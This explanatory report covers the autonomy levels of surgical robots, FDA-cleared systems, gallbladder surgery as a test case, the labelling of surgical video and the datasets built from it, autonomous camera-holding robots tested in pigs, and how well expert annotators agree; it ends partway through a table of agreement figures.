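# Surgeons as supervisors of autonomous surgical robots and as annotators of their training data

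## What can surgical robots do on their own today?

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, positions or moves instruments during an operation. Surgeons control every movement of nearly all the surgical robots in hospitals today. An autonomous surgical system chooses or carries out some surgical actions without a person controlling each movement. Surgeons have to supervise such a system while it acts, and if its software learns from recordings, they also perform the recorded operations and label what the recordings show.

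Much of the research concerns keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy. The surgeon makes a few cuts about a centimetre long in the abdomen, inflates it with gas, and passes a camera and long thin instruments through tubes called ports. The surgeon watches the camera image on a screen while operating. Each instrument pivots where it enters the body, so moving the hand left moves the tip right. Patients tend to recover faster than after open surgery, but the technique is awkward and takes long practice.

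Teleoperation removes much of the awkwardness. The surgeon sits at a console, sees a three-dimensional picture from the camera and moves a pair of handles, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient. Software scales the movements down and filters out tremor. The most widely used machine of this kind is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports almost 7,000 installed units and more than 10 million operations.

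Even with this help, the surgeon chooses every movement, and the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop. In an autonomous system, the arms may look the same, but a program computes each movement from a plan or from live images.

### Six levels of autonomy

Engineers grade autonomy by whether a human or a machine performs each of four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Nagy and Haidegger trace these functions to a 2017 technical report on medical equipment. In a knee replacement, generating means working out possible cuts through the bone, selecting means choosing one set of them, executing means making the cuts, and monitoring means checking that the cuts follow the plan and that the patient is safe.

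The table below follows the definitions in Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. The examples at levels 4 and 5 are hypothetical.

| Level | Generates | Selects | Executes | Monitors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help | da Vinci |
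| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot, for a preprogrammed task | Robot, under supervision | AquaBeam, a water jet that removes prostate tissue according to a finished treatment map |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot proposes plans | Surgeon chooses or revises | Robot | Robot, under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot | Robot, subject to the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot, under supervision | A robot that plans a gallbladder removal and, once approved, could finish it unaided |
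| 5, full autonomy | Robot | Robot, with no approval needed | Robot | Robot | A robot that handles the whole operation and every complication |

A surgeon may supervise a robot at any level of autonomy, so supervision alone does not determine the level. "Supervised autonomy" means the robot carries out a task while a surgeon watches and can correct or stop it. (Nagy and Haidegger also use the phrase as their name for level 3.) A level 3 robot waits for a person to choose among its plans, whereas a level 4 robot chooses for itself and, by Lee and colleagues' definition, must be able to complete the procedure even if the surgeon never intervenes.

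An autonomy grade often fits a single task better than a whole machine or operation. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly judge autonomy one task at a time. For example, a robot might steer its own camera while the surgeon controls every cut.

### What American regulators have cleared

Lee and colleagues searched the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to find out how autonomous surgical robots on the market are. They took all decisions since January 2015 from two databases, ran a keyword search in a third, and collected the records in March and December 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand and assessed the relevant reports alongside company websites. They found 49 distinct robots, of which 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2,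 three (6%) at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5.

The three robots at level 3 do narrow jobs. TSolution One mills bone, Mona Lisa proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. Besides AquaBeam, Lee and colleagues placed at level 2 a robot for steering catheters, a hand-held bone tool that compensates for the surgeon's hand movement, and Senhance, a keyhole robot whose camera can move automatically. Based on the features they list, none of these seven dissects soft tissue in the abdomen by itself.

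The percentages are shares of robot models, not of operations. Lee and colleagues also graded each robot by its most autonomous function, which if anything overstates how autonomous the robots are. Makers had reported machine learning features to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, and those features helped with tasks such as camera control and measurement.

The count stops in December 2023. Later clearances include Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, both controlled by the surgeon (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*). Moon Surgical's Maestro, another newer machine, does more on its own. Its software recognises a surgical instrument in the picture and moves the camera to keep that instrument centred, according to an FDA official's slides from August 2026 (Agler, 2026, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*). This function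 probably belongs at level 2 by the standards that put Senhance there. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes some dental robots that probably belong at level 2 too, since they drill the jawbone or place an implant according to a plan while a clinician supervises.

By December 2026 the FDA's count of robotic systems had passed 50, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. The agency's terms are also changing. Since 2015 it had preferred "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that every cleared system needed the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Agler's slides now list surgical robots with "autonomous assistance features" among autonomous medical devices. The agency issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance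 for surgical robots*).

### Why the same machine gets different grades

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, give a very different picture of the market. They hold that level 4 is already routine in several specialties:

- In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. The lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it as a programmed sequence.
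- In bone milling, the surgeon validates a plan and registers the anatomy, which means matching the plan's coordinates to the patient's actual bone. The robot then removes the bone.
- In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a preplanned dose of radiation to a target inside the skull while the clinician supervises.

Gumbs and colleagues base their grade on the fact that the machine, not the hand, carries out the step that changes the tissue, though they grant that the autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3 because a surgeon still chooses or revises the plan, and they left radiation machines out of their review because these make no incision. The two groups broadly agree about what a bone-milling robot does, but disagree about which of the four functions should decide the grade. Gumbs and colleagues go by execution, while Lee and colleagues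 also consider who generated and selected the plan. The second approach is more useful for understanding what the surgeon still has to decide.

Other papers grade autonomy differently again, so a level number means little without its scale. A table in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2024) puts CyberKnife, a radiosurgery robot, at level 2 to 3. It puts the da Vinci at level 0 in its entry for 2000 and at level 2 in an entry for 2005, when surgeons used it on tumours at the base of the tongue. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* assigns all teleoperated robots to level 0, alongside surgery by hand.

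The preplanned machines, whatever their grade, all work on tissue that moves little or whose movement a machine can track. A surgeon can fix a bone in place, and its shape on the operating table matches its shape on the scan. The docked eye stays still. The skull holds the brain in nearly the same position from one day to the next. ARTAS iX, which works on the scalp, follows each hair follicle with a camera and adjusts when the patient moves. A plan that the surgeon approved beforehand therefore remains valid while the machine carries it out.

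Soft organs lack that stability. Nagy and Haidegger rank surgical environments on a five-level scale, with training models at the bottom, rigid tissue such as bone in the middle, and living soft tissue that moves and changes its connections at the top. An abdominal organ shifts with each breath, stretches when an instrument pulls on it, and separates where a blade cuts it. A path planned on a scan from the day before would therefore be wrong soon after the first pull.

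### The gallbladder as a test case

Researchers studying autonomous soft-tissue surgery most often choose cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. The surgeon lifts the gallbladder, clears the tissue around the duct and the artery, closes both with clips and cuts them. Then the surgeon peels the gallbladder off the liver and takes it out.

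The mistake that surgeons fear most is a bile duct injury. Fat and inflammation can hide the anatomy, and pulling on the gallbladder can bring the main bile duct into line with the cystic duct, so that the two look like one tube. A surgeon who clips and cuts the main duct has blocked the liver's drainage, and the patient may need major reconstructive surgery. To guard against this, surgeons aim for the critical view of safety before they cut anything. It has three conditions:

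1. The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the duct coming out of the liver and the liver's lower edge.
2. The surgeon has separated the lowest third or so of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the surface behind it is visible.
3. Two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder.

The operation suits research because it is common, its steps come in a fairly fixed order, and a camera can show whether the surgeon has met the conditions. It still calls for judgment, because the surgeon decides by looking how clean the triangle must be and whether a strand of tissue counts as a third structure.

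### From plans to learned movements

A robot operating on a gallbladder must respond to what its camera shows, because a plan made in advance won't stay accurate once the robot touches the organ. The robot is controlled by a policy, a trained program that turns camera images and sensor readings into movements. The policy computes a short movement, the robot makes it, and the policy uses a new camera image to compute the next one.

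Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task. When a surgeon demonstrates through a teleoperated robot, the recording pairs each image with the instrument movement the surgeon made at that moment. Training adjusts the policy until its output for a recorded image is close to what the surgeon did. Researchers at Johns Hopkins used imitation learning to build a robot that clipped and cut the duct and artery on eight gallbladders outside the body, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

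Learned policies do not fit neatly into the six levels. At levels 3 and 4, the surgeon can inspect and approve a plan, but a policy that maps images directly to movements may not produce one. The surgeon can approve a task, such as clipping the duct, but cannot review the path beforehand because the policy computes it step by step as the instruments move. The surgeon therefore has to rely more on watching the robot as it works.

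### Autonomy and teleoperated "firsts" in late 2026

Hospitals do not yet use learned control for soft-tissue surgery. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, reports no level 4 or 5 devices in clinical use. It describes work on AI that acts during robotic surgery as almost entirely preclinical, mostly in simulation or on tissue outside the body, with a few experiments in live pigs. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that AI in robotic surgery mainly aids clinicians and has not fundamentally changed their practice.

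In February, *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) reported that a humanoid robot had held the camera while a surgeon opened a sinus behind the nose of a cadaver. This was some of the year's most visible news, but a person teleoperated the robot throughout.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two gallbladder removals on live pigs in July at the University of California San Diego. The team used a Unitree G1, a general-purpose humanoid that anyone can buy, and fitted its wrists with instruments designed for human hands. A senior surgeon at a console controlled the instruments through two handles. The software calculated how to move the robot's arms so that each instrument kept pivoting at its port, but it chose no surgical action, so the system is at level 1 on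 the scale of Lee and colleagues, the same as the da Vinci.

Humans did more of the work than in many da Vinci operations. Surgeons clipped the duct and artery by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot, and a human assistant did most of the camera work and tissue holding. The team had to set up, recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second, and active console time fell from 56 minutes to 32. The second pig had minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver bed. The result is evidence that a cheap, general-purpose robot can hold standard tools steadily enough for this operation, at least in two pigs, but it doesn't show whether software could decide where to cut.

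Some accounts of the work differed from the paper. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* credits one of the operations to two humanoids working side by side, and the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) repeats this. Liang and colleagues report a second humanoid only for a brief part of the first operation. The New York Sun headlined an article by Curl (2026) *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, but explained directly below the headline that skilled surgeons had controlled the robots remotely. A surgeon or surgical fellow also stood at the table in both operations.

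## How is surgical video labelled, and how does a robot assistant use the labels?

People annotate surgical video by adding labels to it, and software learns from these examples to produce similar labels for new video. A robot assistant needs labels at several levels of detail because it has to work out how far the operation has progressed, what the surgeon is doing, and where the instruments and organs are in the picture.

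### The labels in one gallbladder video

The broadest label is the phase, and the annotator marks when each one begins and ends. *Exploring Prototype Networks for Surgical Vision* lists the seven phases used in Cholec80, a public collection of 80 gallbladder removals: preparation, dissection of Calot's triangle (roughly the hepatocystic triangle), clipping and cutting, gallbladder dissection, gallbladder packaging, cleaning and coagulation, and gallbladder retraction. A step is a shorter part of the operation with its own clinical goal, such as freeing the membrane that covers the gallbladder.

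An action triplet describes what one instrument is doing. When the surgeon closes the cystic duct, the annotator might enter "clipper, clip, cystic duct" for one hand and "grasper, retract, gallbladder" for the other. The liver is visible for most of the operation, but it appears in a triplet only while an instrument acts on it. *Rendezvous* (Nwoye, Yu and colleagues, 2021) notes that a grasper may retract, grasp or dissect the gallbladder, and that even experienced surgeons find these actions hard to tell apart without studying the tissue around the tip. According to *Why Deep Surgical Models Fail?* (2022), six instruments, ten verbs and fifteen targets allow 900 triplets, of which researchers kept the 100 most relevant to surgery.

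For segmentation, the annotator outlines each structure in a still image, so that every pixel is assigned to a class such as gallbladder, cystic duct or instrument. It takes less work to draw a box around the structure, or just record that it is visible. *The Dresden Surgical Anatomy Dataset for Abdominal Organ Segmentation* has labels for which organs are visible in each of its 13,195 images, and outlines of eleven structures, each in more than a thousand images.

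To judge safety, the annotator must assess the surgery as well as describe it. For the critical view of safety, the annotator answers yes or no to each of the three conditions. Annotators can also colour the areas where a surgeon should dissect and the areas where dissection would probably injure the patient. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* uses 2,627 images with such zones, from 289 operations in 37 countries.

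Errors are often brief. If the surgeon accidentally makes a hole in the gallbladder, the annotator can mark the moment it happens. Any later repair gets its own labels.

### The SAGES framework

Research groups long defined these labels in their own ways, so one group's "phase" might not match another's. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) therefore brought together 52 surgeons, engineers and other researchers, some of them from industry, to agree on a framework. They used a Delphi process, in which participants vote, discuss the results and vote again. Meireles, Rosman and colleagues (2021), in *SAGES consensus recommendations on an annotation framework for surgical video*, report that 35 people completed both online rounds and that 24 statements reached the required agreement. The framework divides an operation into four levels:

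| Level | Definition | Example in a gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | One of three parts that every operation has, in a fixed order | Access, execution of surgical objectives, closure |
| Step | A part specific to the procedure, with a clinically meaningful goal | Dissecting the hepatocystic triangle |
| Task | A series of actions within a step | Clearing fat and fibrous tissue to reach the critical view |
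| Action | A basic component of a task, usually a verb | Coagulating fatty tissue |

By these definitions, most of Cholec80's seven "phases" are steps. Readers therefore need to know how finely a dataset divides the operation before they can interpret an accuracy figure for phase recognition.

The framework also covers operations in which the surgeon interrupts steps or does them in a different order. Annotators can label idle time, such as when the surgeon is fixing an instrument outside the body, so that software does not learn to associate those images with the surrounding step. They can also link causes to consequences. Meireles and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who burns the colon while dissecting the triangle and then has to repair the burn, which is a new step.

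The recommended labels for anatomy start with a region of the body, then narrow to a general type of structure, a specific organ and the condition of its tissue, such as inflammation. The participants expected annotators to agree readily on instruments, but less readily on anything that requires interpretation.

SAGES did not specify exactly when each step of each operation starts. *A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery* provides written guides for ten types of robotic procedure, including rules for when every segment starts and stops. Annotators have used versions of these guides on thousands of operations.

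### Three gallbladder datasets

Three collections supply much of the labelled gallbladder video in this field:

| Dataset | Videos | Labels | Amount labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 | 80 | Phases and visible instruments | About 184,500 frames with phase labels |
| CholecT50 | 50 | 100 action triplets | About 161,000 triplet instances |
| Endoscapes | 201 | Critical view of safety; outlines of anatomy and instruments | 11,090 frames with safety judgements, 1,933 with outlines |

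These collections overlap, according to *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts*, so adding up their videos would overstate the number of patients. Researchers have also added labels to existing videos. In *Cholec80-CVS*, for example, Ríos, Molina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) assessed the critical view of safety in the Cholec80 videos.

Nwoye and colleagues at the University of Strasbourg and its partner hospitals built CholecT50. Endoscapes also comes from Strasbourg, where 10 senior surgeons and 12 surgical residents performed the operations between 2015 and 2019. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2024) report in *Endoscapes2023, A Critical View of Safety and Surgical Scene Segmentation Dataset* that three trained surgeons independently judged the critical view of safety. The three often disagreed, and the majority answer became the reference label. Three surgeons and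 two computer scientists with experience in the field drew the outlines on the video frames. The public release includes only 493 of the 1,933 outlined frames.

All three conditions for the critical view held in only 6.1% of the labelled frames, so software that always answered "not achieved" would be right about 94% of the time. The small structures that matter most for avoiding a bile duct injury are among the hardest for software to find. In *The Endoscapes Dataset for Surgical Scene Segmentation* (Murali, Alapatt and colleagues, 2023), the best program for finding objects scored about 70 out of 100 on the gallbladder but only 9 on the cystic plate, the surface that appears when the surgeon separates the gallbladder from the liver.

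The mix of labels also varies between hospitals. For *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer* (2024), researchers used the Endoscapes protocol to label 70 videos from a hospital in Sichuan, China. Annotators marked the condition that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder as met in 2–3% of these frames, compared with 16–24% of frames from Strasbourg. Differences in the operations or in the annotators' judgements could explain the gap. A program that had learned the Strasbourg frequency would predict the condition far too often in Sichuan.

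### Who labels the video, and at what cost

A labelling project usually starts with a written protocol. *Surgical data science* recommends detailed guides, extensive training and several annotators for each item. It mentions a 400-page guide for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and argues that rules for surgical video are especially hard to write because annotators must infer what the surgeon intends. *Identifying novel indicators of non-technical skills derived from operative video annotation* used only one annotator, a clinically trained person who labelled full-length appendix operations with a written codebook and software made for sports analysis.

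For an earlier dataset, the Endoscapes team hand-picked 2,854 images in which they considered the critical view assessable. This made the images unrepresentative of a whole operation, so for Endoscapes they sampled frames at regular intervals. The new frames included many awkward views, and the team had to write stricter rules for judging them.

A surgeon first marked three moments in each video: the first cut into the hepatocystic triangle, the point when any of the three conditions could first be judged, and the first clip. The team kept only the video between the second and third moments, which averaged under five minutes per operation. The three surgeons judged one frame every five seconds, the annotators drew outlines on one frame every thirty seconds, and the team reviewed the labels over several rounds. Even after this trimming, the safety labels required almost 100,000 yes-or-no answers,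 or about 500 per operation.

Murali and colleagues describe the safety judgements as cheap, boxes as intermediate and outlines as expensive, but they do not report hours or prices. Their results do show what the expensive labels buy. One program predicted the three safety conditions with an average score of 67.3 out of 100 when it also learned from all 1,933 outlined frames. The score fell to 63.2 with only the 493 public ones, and it was almost the same, 63.3, with boxes on all 1,933 frames. A team starting from scratch might therefore do well to draw many boxes instead of a few outlines. (The Endoscapes team saved no work this way, since they generated the boxes from finished outlines.)

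Another way to save surgeons' time is to ask them only for the labels that need their judgement. Meireles and colleagues suggest testing whether lay workers could label instruments while experienced surgeons label subtler things such as inflammation. Software could also produce initial labels for an expert to correct. *Balancing Ethics and Innovation* argues that this reduces the workload while keeping precision high, but it doesn't say by how much.

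How much correction a first pass needs depends on the software. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 17 AI models on data from seven types of operation, without training them on the surgical labels. The best model scored 26 out of 100 at naming the visible instruments, and none reached 5 on complete triplets. Every model did worse at identifying phases than a rule that always picks the most common phase.

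The models were no better at judging safety. One agreed with the human labels on 71% of the critical-view scores, but only because it kept giving the most common score. Others often marked conditions as achieved when the surgeons had not. If an expert missed such a mistake during review, the dataset would contain unsafe anatomy labelled as safe. The models were small or fairly old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the test is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. It does suggest that a cheap general-purpose model is a poor first annotator for surgery.

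### Teaching a robot to hold the camera

In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera and tries to keep the right part of the body in view. The assistant's hands tire and shake, and the surgeon may have to ask for every change of view. Some robotic holders are steadier, but the surgeon has to steer them with a pedal or head movements. The simplest automatic method is to keep an instrument centred in the picture, as Moon Surgical's Maestro does. This works less well when two instruments are moving and only one of them matters.

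*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera assistant that decides which part of the scene matters. The researchers mounted an ordinary surgical camera on a small industrial robot arm and tested it during complete kidney removals in live pigs. The surgeon did all the cutting, and the robot controlled only the view.

The system first labels each camera image with the phase, step, action triplets and outlines of the instruments and tissues. Gao and colleagues trained it on LN-F30, a set of keyhole kidney removals that experts labelled in all four ways. They also tested the same design on public datasets:

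| Label | Measure | LN-F30 | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Accuracy | 93.9% | 92.8% (Cholec80, gallbladder removal) |
| Step | Accuracy | 89.4% | 61.9% (PSI-AVA, robotic prostate removal) |
| Action triplet | Mean average precision, which rewards finding the right triplets with few false alarms | 84.1% | 48.1% (CholecT45, gallbladder removal) |
| Segmentation | Mean overlap between predicted and reference areas | 75.9% | 68.5% (EndoVis18, robotic kidney procedures in animals) |

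The LN-F30 figures come from one network that learned all four tasks together. Learning them together improved triplet recognition by 2.8 percentage points but slightly worsened the outlines.

Much of the large gap in triplet scores probably comes from how the team defined its labels. It gave a single label to tissues that differ anatomically but call for similar camera work. The renal artery, the renal vein and the ureter, which carries urine to the bladder, all became "conduit". Connective tissue became part of "omentum", a fold of fatty tissue in the abdomen. This left fewer lookalike categories for the network to confuse. A camera assistant may not need to distinguish an artery from a vein, since it should keep either one in view. A robot that clips or cuts would need to, so the 84.1% score does not apply to it.

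### From the surgeon's gaze to a camera movement

Labels describe the scene but do not specify where the camera should point. Gao and colleagues tracked senior surgeons' eyes to find out where they looked while operating on a model with artificial organs and while watching videos of real operations. They analysed 938 labelled frames from the simulated operations and 6,471 from the videos.

The surgeons looked close to the tips of clippers and scissors but usually well away from a grasper that was only holding tissue. They watched the ultrasonic scalpel, which cuts and seals with vibration, closely during dissection and much less when it was idle. They looked more than twice as far from the tip of an irrigator, a rinsing and suction tube, when it held omentum as when it held a conduit. While exposing and cutting the conduits, the surgeons kept looking near these vessels even as they switched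 instruments.

Gao and colleagues turned these patterns into a probability for each location in the image:

$$p(\text{location} \mid \text{triplets, phase}) \propto p(\text{triplets} \mid \text{location}) \times p(\text{location} \mid \text{phase})$$

The first factor on the right is high near instruments whose current action tends to draw a surgeon's gaze. It also gives less weight to minor actions when one action clearly dominates. The second factor is a bell-shaped curve around the area that matters in the current phase, narrow for delicate work and wide when the surgeon needs an overview. The system estimates that the surgeon is looking at the location with the highest probability.

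The camera should not chase every glance, however. When several places bleed, surgeons often keep a steady, wide view while they suction one spot after another. The system therefore compares the value of moving the camera with the value of waiting:

$$J(a) = E_{\text{view}}(a) \times E_{\text{trend}}(a) - C_{\text{cost}}(a)$$

Here $a$ is either "move" or "wait". $E_{\text{view}}$ measures how much the action would improve the view of the areas that probably interest the surgeon. $E_{\text{trend}}$ reflects where the surgeon's attention is heading, so the camera tends to stay still if the surgeon will probably look back towards the centre soon. $C_{\text{cost}}$ penalises frequent movements and tiny corrections. The system chooses the action with the higher value of $J$.

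Expert rules set the balance between these terms. Gao and colleagues stored the rules in a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking surgical situations to suitable camera behaviour. During risky dissection, the settings keep the working area close to the centre of the view. When the surgeon is moving tissue out of the way, the settings allow instruments to be near the edge or briefly out of view.

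In one pig, for example, the system recognised a grasper holding omentum and an ultrasonic scalpel dissecting it. The scalpel's working area drifted towards the edge of the picture, so the system set the scalpel, rather than the grasper, as the new centre of the view. A controller converted this target into arm movements that kept the camera pivoting at its port. The delay from image to response stayed below 120 milliseconds. Engineers can trace such a movement back to particular labels and rules, which is much harder with a policy that maps images directly to movements.

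Gao and colleagues also tested how much each part contributed by running each version five times on simulated gallbladder removals on a model. A basic version that followed the most active instruments made an average of 23.8 mistaken camera movements per run. Adding the triplet-based gaze patterns cut this to 9.4, and adding the phase cut it to 1.0. The full system made slightly more mistaken movements, at 1.6, but far fewer needless small corrections.

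### Kidney removals in live pigs

Two surgeons each removed one kidney from a different pig while the robot held the camera. A department head with 27 years of experience finished in 16.2 minutes, and nobody took over the camera except to wipe the lens during brief pauses. The robot worked without human involvement for 90.8% of that operation. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35.4 minutes, and people had to adjust the camera by hand four times. In that operation, the robot worked without human involvement 76.6% of the time.

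The main failure arose from a mistaken label. The second pig's bowel swelled until it resembled connective tissue, which the dataset labelled as omentum. When the surgeon steadied the bowel with the scalpel, the system misclassified the action as dissecting omentum. The error lasted too long for the system's short-term safeguard to filter it out, and the camera moved inappropriately, touched the bowel and got dirty. A person then had to clean the lens and restore the view. Gao and colleagues found no tissue injury from the robot's camera movements, and both pigs survived the operation. A separate label for connective tissue might not have helped, because the swollen bowel looked so much like that tissue.

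For comparison, a human assistant held the camera while a surgeon removed the second pig's other kidney. Gao and colleagues report that this took 21.0 minutes, compared with 25.8 with the robot, and they attribute the difference mainly to lens cleaning. But 25.8 is exactly the average of the two robot-assisted operations, one of which the expert performed on a different pig. The robot-assisted operation on the second pig took 35.4 minutes, 14.4 minutes longer than the one with the human assistant.

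The robot kept the view steadier and better centred than the human assistant did. In matched clips of 80 frames, the picture moved by an average of 1.7 pixels per frame with the robot and 3.9 with the human. During dissection around the kidney, the scalpel's working area was near the centre 78% of the time with the robot and 46% with the human. Most of the workload ratings also favoured the robot. But the designers built the system largely to centre the view, so better centring does not by itself show that the operation was safer. The comparison also included only one kidney operation with a human assistant, so it cannot separate the effect of the robot from ordinary differences between operations.

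The team ran more repetitions on the artificial gallbladder model, where the same surgeon worked five times with the robot and five times with each of three human assistants. The task took an average of 122 seconds with the robot and 110 with an expert assistant who knew the surgeon well. It took longer with the other two assistants, a trained robotics researcher and a novice, than with the robot. Times with the robot and with the expert each varied by about 30 seconds, so the 12-second gap between them may be due to chance. The expert often moved the camera to the next area just before the surgeon finished with the current one.

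Gao and colleagues plan larger trials, automatic lens cleaning, and ways for the system to hold back when it is uncertain. To move the system to a new operation, the team has to gather the experts' rules again by hand.

### Learning camera work from recorded events

*Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives camera rules from recordings instead. Its software searches surgical videos for three kinds of event: an instrument working on tissue, the camera moving closer or further away, and smoke or dirt spoiling the view. It records how the camera moved during each event and groups events with similar circumstances and camera responses. Each group becomes a reusable strategy. A model that processes images and text then learns to use the live picture to choose a strategy and a direction of movement.

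Surgeons still label some video, mainly to check the results. The software scored 0.86 out of 1 for locating events when compared with surgeons' labels, and its strategy groups largely matched the experts' interpretation. On silicone models and pig tissue outside the body, the system centred the view with 35% less error than junior surgeons and reduced shaking by 62%. Learning from recordings could spare experts much of the rule-writing that Gao and colleagues' method requires, but it also copies camera operators' bad habits. Gao and colleagues' test was stronger because their robot worked in a moving, bleeding body through entire operations.

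## How well do expert annotators agree?

Annotators can settle some labels by looking more closely, such as whether an instrument is a clipper. But many of the labels that matter most in surgery have no such fact to check against. Fat, scar and membrane merge into one another, so an outline depends on where the annotator thinks one layer ends. Phases overlap because surgeons go back and forth between tasks. In *Surgeons vs. Computer Vision* (2025), consultants asked to name the phase in short clips complained that some clips lay "in between phases". Labelling tissue as safe to cut means predicting what would happen if someone cut there, and most recordings don't show anyone doing so.

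Researchers can't use patient outcomes to check whether experts have labelled the critical view of safety correctly, because bile duct injuries are rare and no dataset labelled for the critical view records them, as Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) note in *When accuracy hides risk*. Researchers therefore ask several experts the same question and measure how often their answers match.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of frames on which two people give the same answer. It can be high simply because one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

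$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator answered at random in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two surgeons judge whether each of 100 frames shows the critical view. Both say yes to 20 frames, both say no to 60, and each says yes to 10 that the other says no to. They agree on 80 frames, so $p_o$ is 0.80. Each says yes to 30 frames in total. By chance, both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the frames and no to 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

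*Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment and Vision-Language-Model-based Surgical Planning* (2026) describes a widely used scale on which a kappa of 0.41–0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61–0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. But kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the two surgeons had both said yes to 75 frames and no to 5, with the same 20 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 0.80 but kappa would fall to about 0.22.

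A low kappa of this kind sometimes reflects a real fault. In *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026) had three expert surgeons review videos of 279 gallbladder removals and judge whether the critical view of safety (CVS) was achieved. They compared the majority judgment with the operating surgeons' written reports and with software from Theator. The reports and the software each matched the majority in 73.8% of operations, but kappa was 0.13 for the reports and 0.45 for the software. The operating surgeons had recorded the critical view as achieved in nearly every report, including 59 of the 72 operations in which the experts judged it was not.

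In other cases, a low kappa mostly reflects an uneven mix of labels. In *OmniRAS*, Borgioli, Getty and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to name the tissue an instrument was acting on. The annotators agreed on 76% of frames, but kappa was 0.35 because a single category made up 76% of the frames. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.76. Readers need the raw agreement and the frequency of each answer to interpret a kappa.

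### Agreement on safety, phases and places to cut

When raters give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the videos, and its maximum is 1.

In *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety in 283 laparoscopic cholecystectomy videos* (2024), Grüter, Daams and colleagues had one surgeon and one resident (a surgeon in training) score each video from 0 to 6. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* summarises an earlier study by Korndorffer and colleagues that used eight surgeons. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, three experts rated proposed incision lines in stomach operations from clearly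 unsafe to ideal.

| Judgement | Raters and material | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical view achieved or not | 3 surgeons, 279 videos | Kappa 0.48–0.64 between pairs | Dayan and colleagues |
| Critical view achieved or not | 8 surgeons, 385 videos | Kappa 0.6 (93% raw agreement) | *Systematic review* |
| Critical view, scored 0–6 | 19 surgeons and 31 residents, two raters for each of 283 videos | Intraclass correlation 0.63 for the average of two raters | Grüter and colleagues |
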